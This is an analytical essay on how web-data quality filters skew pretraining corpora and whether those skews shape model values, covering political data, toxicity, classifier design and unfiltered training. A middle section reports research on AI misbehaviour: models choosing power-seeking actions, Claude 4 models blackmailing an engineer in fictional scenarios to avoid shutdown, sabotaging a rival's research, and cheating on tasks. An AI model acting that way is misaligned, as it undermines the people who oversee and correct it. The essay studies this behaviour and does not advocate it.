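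The *SmolLM2* comparison doesn't show how these filters affect creative writing, because none of its six reported tests requires a model to write anything. Its two corpora would make a good test, since FineWeb-Edu's classifier lowers the share of creative writing in web data, while DataComp-LM's nearly triples it.

Godey and colleagues did test writing, using the language model judge that tended to prefer their models' text. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, compared continuations of children's stories, French financial news, book summaries and scientific abstracts. It rated their 8-billion-parameter model's abstracts above those of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, although their model did worse on science benchmarks. A multiple-choice score would not have shown this difference, but we can't credit the filter for it, because the models came from different developers and differed in much more than their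 data. The judge is also a close relative of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose ratings trained the filter, so the two may favor similar prose. It would be fairer to have people compare writing by the four small models that Godey and colleagues trained on differently filtered data.

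## Do the skews change the values that models express?

Values are harder to measure than lost skills, which are fairly easy to measure because a test of skill has right answers. A model expresses values when it takes a position on a question with no agreed answer, such as whether to restrict immigration, or when it chooses between finishing a task and following the rules. For a quality or safety score to change these values, it would have to change the mix of outlooks in the training text, the model would have to learn to approve or assume different things as a result, and the difference would have to survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Researchers have studied all three effects, but mostly without a quality filter.

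### Political and religious text

To measure the politics of training data, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the corpora behind three families of open models. They had language models label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral:

| Corpus | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
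|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (pretraining) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 (pretraining, Olmo 3) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (late pretraining, Olmo 3) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3's preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Dolmino 3 is more heavily filtered than Dolma 3, but the left-leaning share of their political documents is almost the same, at 62% and 64%. Ceron and colleagues conclude that filtering and curation seem to have only a limited effect on a corpus's overall politics.

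The comparison only weakly supports that conclusion. Dolmino 3 is a different mix of sources, not a filtered copy of Dolma 3. Olmo 3's developers had already ranked Dolma 3's web pages by quality, so neither corpus shows what the crawl looked like before scoring. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which the team calls the least curated, lean further left, but they also differ from the other two in age and sources. On a test set of news articles, the labelling method found only 75% of the right-leaning articles and 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher.

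Filtering with FineWeb-Edu's classifier multiplied the share of pages about religion by 1.7 in Wettig and colleagues' corpus. This is a change in topic, and it doesn't show which values the pages express, because a page about religion may preach, report or criticise.

Subject and political outlook tend to go together. In Ceron and colleagues' samples, right-leaning documents dwelt more on Christianity, taxation and gun laws, and left-leaning ones on minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing. A filter that favours pages about religion could therefore add right-leaning text, and a safety filter that flags too many mentions of gay or transgender people could remove left-leaning text, even if political outlook itself affected neither score. These effects might add up or cancel out. Finding out would require labelling the pages of one crawl by outlook and comparing those a filter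 keeps with those it drops.

### Do models follow the politics of their data?

Ceron and colleagues also compared the corpora with the models trained on them. For each of eight policy issues, such as migration or social welfare, they scored a corpus as (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents in support and O is the number opposed. They scored each model by its answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, with 2,160 answers per statement across different wordings. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88.

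This sounds like strong evidence that models absorb the politics of their data, but the corpora are too alike to show it. Across the eight issues, the stances of the four pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. Olmo 3's base model had a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3. If Dolma 3 has a correlation of 0.96 with some other corpus, then the model's correlation with that other corpus must be at least

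0.92 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.77

So the model would match a corpus it had never trained on nearly as well as its own training corpus. Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations don't establish a cause.

An older experiment does vary the text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models from 2019, separately on each of six corpora. Each corpus contained left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. The researchers first removed hateful posts to avoid creating hateful models. They gave the resulting models the political compass test, which uses responses to 62 statements to calculate a social score and an economic score, each from −10 to 10.

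The models generally moved towards the politics of their new training text. In the most striking case, training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most shifts were much smaller. RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 with the Reddit corpora and 0.64 with the news corpora. The team also built hate-speech detectors from the differently leaning versions of RoBERTa. The detectors had nearly the same overall accuracy, but their accuracy on hate speech against particular groups varied from one detector to another.

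This experiment used extreme amounts of partisan text. All of the added text in a partisan corpus came from one side, whereas political documents of any kind make up about 6% of Dolma 3. If the effect were proportional to the amount of partisan text, a filter that changed its share by one percentage point would move the social score by about 0.016, which is far too small to detect or worry about.

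### Text about AI

Newer work suggests that proportionality is a bad assumption. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's conduct depends on how its pretraining text describes AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens from DataComp-LM's corpus, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text. They trained one model on the unfiltered data. For another, they used a blocklist to remove the 9.3% of pretraining data in documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines and other non-human characters as evil. For two more, they added about 1% machine-written documents to the unfiltered data. These documents showed AIs facing a high-stakes choice and behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

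The test described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own ends against the wishes of the people in charge. For example, an AI designing its successor could make the new model loyal to itself. The machine-written documents covered situations like those in the article-based questions, but the team wrote none for the textbook-based questions:

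| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article-based questions | Misaligned choices, textbook-based questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding 1% of the right text changed the model's choices more than removing 9% of the existing documents. The drop on the textbook-based questions shows that the model hadn't merely memorised answers. The effect seems to depend on how directly the text bears on the behaviour, and the total amount of text is a poor guide to it.

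This is the closest anyone has come to showing that a filter can change a model's values, but the filter is a blocklist aimed at one subject. An ordinary quality score might have a similar effect by accident. FineWeb-Edu's classifier cuts entertainment pages to a fifth of their former share and nearly quadruples the share of science and technology pages, so it could plausibly remove science fiction about murderous computers while adding research papers on how AI systems deceive people. Tice and colleagues did not test this, and it's not obvious what the net effect would be.

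The experiment has other limits. The team had the budget for only one training run per condition, and choosing between two written options is very different from using tools to finish a job. The team replaced the removed documents with repeats of the remaining ones, and this repetition might have had a small effect of its own.

### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

A skew can also have the opposite effect from the one a developer expects. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the team trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus a varying amount of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%, and the team trained each version twice. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and had the Perspective API score their continuations of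 two sets of prompts from 0 to 100:

| Later treatment | ToxiGen prompts, C4 only | ToxiGen prompts, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
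| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the other model before any treatment but less toxic after every treatment, though only slightly after supervised fine-tuning. With steering, the benefit peaked when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan and declined at higher percentages.

Steering works by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activity the other way. A model has more concepts than separate directions, so concepts overlap. If v is the toxicity direction and u is the direction for some other concept, both of length 1, then a push of size a against toxicity also changes the other concept by −a(v · u). Li and colleagues call the largest such overlap a concept's entanglement. In a toy model, they found that a rare concept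 became less entangled as they added examples of it. They propose that training on 4chan gave the larger models a more distinct concept of toxicity, which later methods could suppress with fewer side effects. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity did recognise toxic text better when the model had been trained on 4chan, but only by about one percentage point on average.

The size of the benefit depends on how much added loss on ordinary text one accepts. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model, so the two bottom-row scores don't compare the models at equal loss. At similar losses, the 4chan model's advantage remains large on ToxiGen but nearly disappears on RealToxicityPrompts, where medium steering of the 4chan model gave a toxicity score of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the clean model gave 13.3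 at 2.88.

Tice and colleagues saw a similar reversal. Before fine-tuning, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaving AIs made the most misaligned choices, but after fine-tuning it made fewer than the model trained on unfiltered data. A skew's final effect can therefore be the opposite of the effect measured in the base model.

### The case that later training outweighs pretraining

Developers could reply that hardly anyone uses a base model, and that skews in the pretraining text may not matter if later training sets a model's values.

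Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence for that view in *Value Drifts*. They fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and repeatedly asked them 550 questions about 11 contested topics. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, and the direction of the change depended on the training examples. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, the probability of a neutral answer barely changed, while that of a supportive answer rose by 15 points.

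Preference training usually changed the models' stances much less, because the better and worse answers in a standard dataset tend to express the same values. When the team built a dataset in which the two answers expressed different values, preference training did shift the models' stances. Even with a standard dataset, one method raised support on climate change by 27 points.

So a few thousand steps of fine-tuning can change a model's answers about immigration. But Bhatia and colleagues did not vary the pretraining data, and they leave its contribution to future work. To show that fine-tuning erases a skew, they would have needed to apply the same fine-tuning to two base models that differed only in their pretraining text. Even then, a model that gives neutral answers about immigration could still favour one side when it summarises a news story on the subject.

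Ceron and colleagues' results don't settle the matter either. Olmo 3's stances pointed the same way before and after fine-tuning. But the pretraining data leans left and the fine-tuning examples lean left more strongly, so this consistency doesn't show that pretraining had fixed the stances.

Tice and colleagues did make the right comparison, giving all four of their models the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then the same preference training on 270,000 pairs of answers. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model then made misaligned choices 34% of the time, and the model that had read about well-behaved AIs 9% of the time. The gap between them had been 45 − 9 = 36 points and was now 25, so about

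25 / 36 ≈ 70%

of it remained. The system prompt was new, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the training. More importantly, the safety examples in that training were mostly about toxicity and dangerous requests, and the test was about deception and power-seeking. Fine-tuning aimed at the tested behaviour might have closed more of the gap.

Stories of well-behaved AIs worked nearly as well when the team added them only in the last 1% of pretraining. Some developers apply their strictest filters in the final phase of pretraining. If the finding holds for other kinds of text, a skew in that phase could have more influence than the same skew earlier.

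### What later training doesn't reach

A pretraining skew may survive in situations that later training doesn't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Teaching Claude Why*, which investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, while the scenarios gave them tools and let them act alone. The team thinks the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story, much of it probably from science fiction.

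In one of their tests, where the model could sabotage a rival's research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They also trained a base model on stories about well-behaved AIs, none written to be about blackmail, and it misbehaved less. A larger collection of such stories, along with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the improvement from this kind of document lasted through reinforcement learning.

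These results show that a model can apply values from documents to situations the documents don't mention. They are less direct evidence about filters, because the team chose the documents for the values they express and added them after pretraining.

The same experiments show how narrow the effects of later training can be. The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests, and misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training still often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape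 Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a similar result from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. After standard alignment training, their model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The misbehaviour was linked to learning to cheat on tasks, so the result is evidence that later training can fail to remove misbehaviour, but not that values from pretraining persist.

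Later training can also affect how a model behaves in situations unlike the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues got their most efficient result from 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Training on these conversations matched the effect of about 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test, even though the AI in the conversations never had to resist a temptation itself.

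This suggests that the skews from quality filters probably affect models least on the topics developers worry about. Fine-tuning data contain many careful answers about immigration and abortion. They are much less likely to contain examples of how to describe a farming town or a Pentecostal service, so a model might still rely on assumptions in its pretraining text for these subjects. Fine-tuning can also add its own skews, as when reward models steer a chatbot towards mainstream English. Ziems and colleagues argue that developers need to attend to human values at every stage, not only after pretraining, but no experiment shows that the skew from a quality score is large enough to justify that effort.

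### An experiment that would test the whole chain

No published experiment appears to run from an ordinary quality filter all the way to the values of a fine-tuned model. The pieces for one exist. A team could start with a single crawl, remove only duplicates and garbled pages, and make four training sets of equal size:

- pages chosen at random
- the pages FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores highest
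- the pages DataComp-LM's classifier scores highest
- random pages with the same topics and formats as FineWeb-Edu's selection

The last set would separate the effect of subject matter from the effect of the classifier's preferences within a subject. Before training any models, the team would label the political, religious and moral outlook of the text in each set. If the sets hardly differed, large effects on the models' values would be unlikely, though small amounts of well-targeted text could still matter.

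They would then train at least two models on each set, give them all the same fine-tuning, and test them before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples should cover only some of the tested topics, to show whether skews survive mainly on the topics left out. The tests should include tasks such as summarising a dispute or advising a user, because a model can learn to answer direct questions neutrally.

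The test needs a lot of questions. If two models each choose between two answers about evenly, and their answers are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(2 × 0.25 / n)

for n questions. With the 550 questions in *Value Drifts*, that is 3 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 6 points could easily be chance. With the 4,174 questions in *Alignment Pretraining*, the limit is about 2 points. Differences between training runs would add to the uncertainty, which is the reason for training more than one model per set.

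A standard DataComp-LM run for a model with 7 billion parameters takes 3,700 GPU hours, so the eight models would need about 30,000. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 GPU hours for each of their models.

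## Can the skews be reduced without losing the benefits?

Some skews have specific remedies. A developer can filter within a chosen mixture of topics, correct a score for step length, or match document lengths between the reference corpus and the crawl. Each remedy works only on a correlate that is already known. More general remedies change the score, the rule that turns scores into a selection, or the amount of text the filter removes.

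### Combining several classifiers

For the Nemotron-CC dataset, Su and colleagues combined DataComp-LM's classifier with their own two educational-value classifiers. They ranked the pages by each classifier, divided each ranking into 20 equal tiers, and gave every page the highest tier it reached in any ranking. A page can therefore reach a high tier with a high score from only one of the three classifiers.

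This admits many more pages because different classifiers favor such different ones. In one crawl snapshot, FineWeb-Edu's and DataComp-LM's classifiers gave high scores to 11.4 million pages between them, but only 10% of those got high scores from both. FineWeb-Edu's most common sources included Britannica, Wikipedia and NASA, while DataComp-LM's included LiveJournal, IMDb and a fan-fiction archive.

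The combined score rated 25% of tokens as high quality, compared with 8% to 14% for single classifiers. Models with 8 billion parameters averaged 59.4% on nine tests when trained on the combined selection, and 58.4% when trained on the selection from DataComp-LM's classifier alone. That lead depends entirely on one test, Social IQA, where the DataComp-LM model scored 33.9%, about what guessing would give. Without that test, the DataComp-LM model leads 61.5% to 61.1%. The main advantage of combining classifiers here was keeping about twice as much text with similar results.

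Combining documents chosen by different classifiers can reduce a skew that the classifiers don't share. For example, DataComp-LM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers skew document length in opposite directions. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) reports that documents chosen by DataComp-LM's classifier average 2,500 characters and those chosen by FineWeb-Edu's average 5,100, compared with about 3,500 in a random sample. Equal numbers of documents from the two would average 3,800.

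A shared skew behaves differently. In the earlier two-group example, the second group's scores were half a standard deviation lower, and keeping the top 10% cut its share of the data from 50% to 29%. Combining scores changes that share as follows, with the filter still keeping 10%:

| Score used | Second group's share |
|---|---|
| One score | 29% |
| Higher of two unrelated scores, same shift in both | 26% |
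| Average of four scores, same shift in all | 24% |
| Higher of two unrelated scores, opposite shifts | 50% |

The third row is based on an assumed correlation of 0.5 between each pair of the four scores. Averaging the scores cancels some of the random variation between texts, which reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.79, but it leaves the half-point shift unchanged. The gap between the groups therefore grows to 0.63 standard deviations.

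In *FIRE*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a weighted average of four scores, for writing style, facts, educational value and required expertise. They put the scores on a common scale by having GPT-4o compare texts at each level of each score with random texts, then gave less weight to scores that overlapped with the others. Models with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 50.0% on eight tests when trained on data chosen this way, compared with 48.1% for the best single score and 47.5% for random data. A plain average of the four scores did worse than random data, at 47.1%. But all four scores came from the same language model's judgments, and reducing the weight of overlapping scores can't remove any bias they all share.

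Su and colleagues compared which websites each classifier favoured, but didn't test for dialect or for who wrote the pages. They also found that hand-written rules and a perplexity filter removed 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. When they exempted high-scoring pages from these filters, the MMLU score rose from 54.1 to 57.5, with little change on other tests.

### Purpose-built classifiers

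Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a classifier that the company built after testing the two standard ones, from DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu. Staff tested them on a small set of web documents they had picked as clearly good or clearly bad, including some meant to mislead a classifier, such as well-written text on taboo subjects. DataComp-LM's classifier scored a random good document above a random bad one 65% of the time, and FineWeb-Edu's did so 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

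The company trained the new classifier on several hundred thousand documents that a language model had labelled as worth keeping or not. It oversampled rare formats so that the classifier would see enough of them, and adjusted the labelling instructions until the labels mostly matched its staff's judgments. The classifier scored 91% on the hand-picked set. Models needed about 35% more compute to reach the same loss on general web text when trained on data selected by DataComp-LM's classifier instead of the new one.

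This is closer to a test for spurious correlates than most developers get, because a classifier that confuses subject with quality should fail on a good page about a taboo subject. But the published 91% figure covers the whole set, so it doesn't show how the classifier did on such pages. The company also reports no comparison by dialect or author.

It also separated mathematics, code and science before applying filtering rules, and wrote different rules for each, because standard hand-written rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in its final web collections of these subjects.

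### Classifiers that work across languages

Many languages have too little trusted text to train their own classifier. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier can learn from other languages instead. They trained one on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to filter French pages. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered pages averaged 41.5% on French benchmarks, compared with 40.9% when the classifier was trained on French and 39.5% without a quality filter.

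The team can't tell why this works. The classifier may have learned something general about good writing, or it may have learned the formatting of its reference texts, such as Wikipedia markup and instruction templates, which looks similar in every language. If it learned the formatting, it would score text in each new language partly on formatting rather than quality.

They also tried to make their classifiers rely less on fluency. As negative examples, they used pages that an earlier classifier had scored between the 50th and 75th percentiles, which tend to be fluent but uninformative, instead of random web pages. French results rose from 40.9% to 41.7%, but resampling the classifier's training data can change French scores by 0.8 points, so the gain may be noise. The method also risks teaching the new classifier to reject good pages in an informal style, if the earlier classifier gave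 them middling scores.

Sabolčec and colleagues tested their adapted English classifiers for a skew, using the questions on regional and cultural knowledge, and found no clear loss from the adaptation. They limit this conclusion to cases where the original English classifier is unbiased. Another of their tests shows why this limit matters. To check that the classifier worked in less common languages, they had a language model write encyclopaedia-style articles and confirmed that these outscored ordinary web pages. They counted this as success, but a classifier that mistakes encyclopaedic style for quality would also pass.

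The classifier gives lower scores overall in languages it wasn't trained on, so a single cutoff would remove too many pages in those languages. The team prevents this skew by keeping the top 10% of pages within each language.

### Sampling by score

A developer can also keep the same score but select texts at random, with higher-scoring texts more likely to be chosen, instead of applying a cutoff. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) took this approach. The team first asked GPT-3.5-turbo which of two texts had better writing style, contained more facts and trivia, had more educational value, or required more expertise. The model compared about 250,000 pairs on each question. The team used pairs because the model was more reliable at comparing texts than at grading them one at a time. When it ranked ten documents by writing style, its rank correlation with the team's own order was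 0.79 using pairs and 0.61 using grades.

To turn comparisons into scores, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies many reward models:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_B − s_A)))

Two texts with equal scores each win half the time, and a text that scores one point higher wins about 73% of the time. The team trained a small model to predict scores that fit the comparisons, then scored a corpus of 260 billion tokens. They selected documents at random, without repeats, with probabilities proportional to

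exp(s / τ)

The temperature τ sets how much the score matters. The method approaches a strict cutoff as τ nears zero and random choice as τ grows. At τ = 2, with scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a document scoring two standard deviations above another is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn.

Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens chosen in each way:

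| Selection | Perplexity on held-out text | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.96 | 44.9 |
| Educational value, top-scoring only | 10.59 | 46.7 |
| Educational value, sampled at τ = 2 | 8.91 | 46.7 |
| Required expertise, top-scoring only | 11.54 | 43.9 |
| Required expertise, sampled at τ = 2 | 8.93 | 46.0 |
| Writing style, top-scoring only | 10.53 | 43.4 |
| Writing style, sampled at τ = 2 | 8.90 | 45.0 |

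For educational value, sampling kept the whole average gain and avoided the damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text. It also beat random selection on all ten tests, whereas the strict cutoff always made at least one test worse. The other two scores in the table helped only with sampling, and even then writing style hardly helped.

### Why sampling shrinks a skew but doesn't remove it

In the two-group example, each group's share of a small sample is proportional to its average value of exp(s/τ). The second group's half-point shift multiplies this average by exp(−0.5/τ), so

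second group / first group = exp(−0.5/τ)

The second group makes up 29% of the selected data under the strict cutoff, about 38% at τ = 1 (39% if the developer keeps a full tenth of the pool), and about 44% at τ = 2, where the ratio is 0.78. The ratio reaches 1 only when τ is infinite, which means ignoring the score.

Softer sampling also selects much less strongly for high scores. In a single group with normally distributed scores, keeping the top 10% raises the average score by about 1.75 standard deviations, while sampling at τ = 2 raises it by at most 0.5. The QuRating results are encouraging because benchmark performance didn't get worse even though selection was much weaker.

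Wettig and colleagues checked for skews themselves, using the personal and business websites from *AboutMe*. They sampled 10% of the pages at τ = 2, so 10% is again the neutral retention rate:

| Score | Highest retention rates | Lowest retention rates |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Art therapists, 17%; celebrants, 16% | YouTubers, 8%; hackers, 8% |
| Facts and trivia | Postdoctoral fellows, 19% | Manicurists, 6% |
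| Educational value | Pathologists, 18% | Bands, 6% |
| Required expertise | Postdoctoral fellows, 22% | Quilters, 6%; florists, 7% |

These rates are slightly more balanced than those of the older filters in *AboutMe*, but the team found much larger differences when they kept only the top-scoring pages. Some differences are intended, since research pages require more expertise than florists' pages. Others are harder to defend. For example, the team notes that the scores for facts and expertise lowered the share of several roles that people associate with women, such as manicurist and quilter.

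Sampling can't correct errors in the scores themselves. Some pages rated highly for educational value were only about schools and universities and didn't teach anything. The scores also favoured English, even though the team had instructed GPT-3.5-turbo to ignore the language, length and order of the texts. They dealt with length more reliably by comparing excerpts with the same number of tokens, and reduced the effect of order by presenting each pair in both orders. They did not test whether the remaining skews affected the trained models.

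### Removing less

The third kind of remedy is to keep more of the web. Turki and colleagues found that keeping 15% of French pages instead of 10% raised the average from 40.6% to 42.1%, while the Spanish average rose from 38.6% to 39.0%. Nait Saada and colleagues report that the best share to keep depends on the available compute.

Reflection AI divided its English web text into 20 quality tiers and trained increasingly large models on different numbers of the top tiers. The smallest models did best with three tiers, or 15% of the tokens, and the largest with six, or 30%. Because its Beam model was much larger than any of these, the company kept nine tiers, or 45%. It repeated the better tiers up to about twice, which was roughly 10% more compute-efficient than treating all nine alike.

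In the two-group example, keeping the top 45% leaves the second group with 39% of the data instead of 29%. Repeating the better tiers would lower the second group's share somewhat. Reflection AI chose its cutoff to improve the model, not to make the data more representative, so for a large model the two aims partly coincide.

### Training without a filter

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, take this trend to its limit and argue that with enough compute, the best filter is none. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token collection of Common Crawl text and applied five filters to it:

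| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Little repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
| DataComp-LM (RefinedWeb, duplicates removed, plus the quality classifier) | 2.1% |

They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the data as needed, and measured the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but the best with enough training and models of at least 330 million parameters. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign that it would ever do better on unfiltered data than on data from any of the first four filters.

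The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so the models had to train on them a huge number of times. To check whether the repetition explained the result, the team gave the DataComp-LM filter 100 million tokens instead. The unfiltered sample still did better with enough compute.

Large models also tolerated deliberate junk. The team added documents with shuffled words, in amounts up to eight times the original sample. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better on most of these mixtures than on the original sample alone, presumably because shuffled documents still show which words occur together.

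Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can process bad text separately from good text. They prove a version of this for a much simpler model, a linear map of rank r that has to learn several tasks whose inputs don't overlap. Its lowest possible error is

σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + noise

where each σ² is the contribution of one independent component of the combined tasks, from largest to smallest. If the rank is at least the number of components, only the noise remains and extra tasks do no harm. Otherwise, the tasks compete for space. This doesn't cover text that is fluent but false, which the team expects to be harmful at any size. In a brief check of four MMLU subjects, they found far more web pages that supported the correct answers than contradicted them.

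### How much compute it would take

The team compared unfiltered text with RefinedWeb's filter on samples of up to 10 billion tokens to estimate how much compute would make no filter the best choice for the full 240 trillion tokens. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text won after about one pass over the smallest sample and about ten passes over the largest. Larger models needed fewer passes. The team fitted a power law relating sample size to the compute needed, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four passes over the data. Both fits gave an estimate of about 10³⁰ operations for the full 240 trillion tokens.

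A standard approximation gives the scale of such a run:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

With 10³⁰ operations and four passes over 240 trillion tokens, one could train a model with about 170 trillion parameters. With the same number of operations but 600 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 17 trillion parameters and training would take about 42 passes over the collection.

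By the same formula, pretraining Beam, which has 23.4 billion active parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1/300,000 of that amount. Mohri and colleagues put the largest current training runs near 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 1/2,000 of the same amount, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. They expect filtering to remain important while compute is limited.

The extrapolation is also very long, since the full collection is 24,000 times as large as the largest sample tested. It covers only filtering by RefinedWeb's rules, so it doesn't predict when unfiltered text would overtake text selected by a modern quality classifier. The experiments also used dense models, whereas Beam and many other current models activate only some of their parameters for each token.

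The team tested the models on C4 and FineWeb-Edu, which are themselves filtered, and on Cosmopedia, which is synthetic. This makes the main result more impressive in one way, because unfiltered training won even at predicting text that filters favour. But the test data leaves out the text that filters tend to remove. Results on three benchmarks were noisier but broadly similar, and none of the benchmarks measures dialect or local knowledge. A model trained on everything would probably predict dialect better, but this experiment doesn't test that.

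An unfiltered crawl is also skewed toward product pages and toward text by people with easy internet access. A developer who wanted a different balance would still have to choose one. The results also don't count against safety filters, because a model large enough to learn from nearly any text could also learn from instructions for making a weapon.
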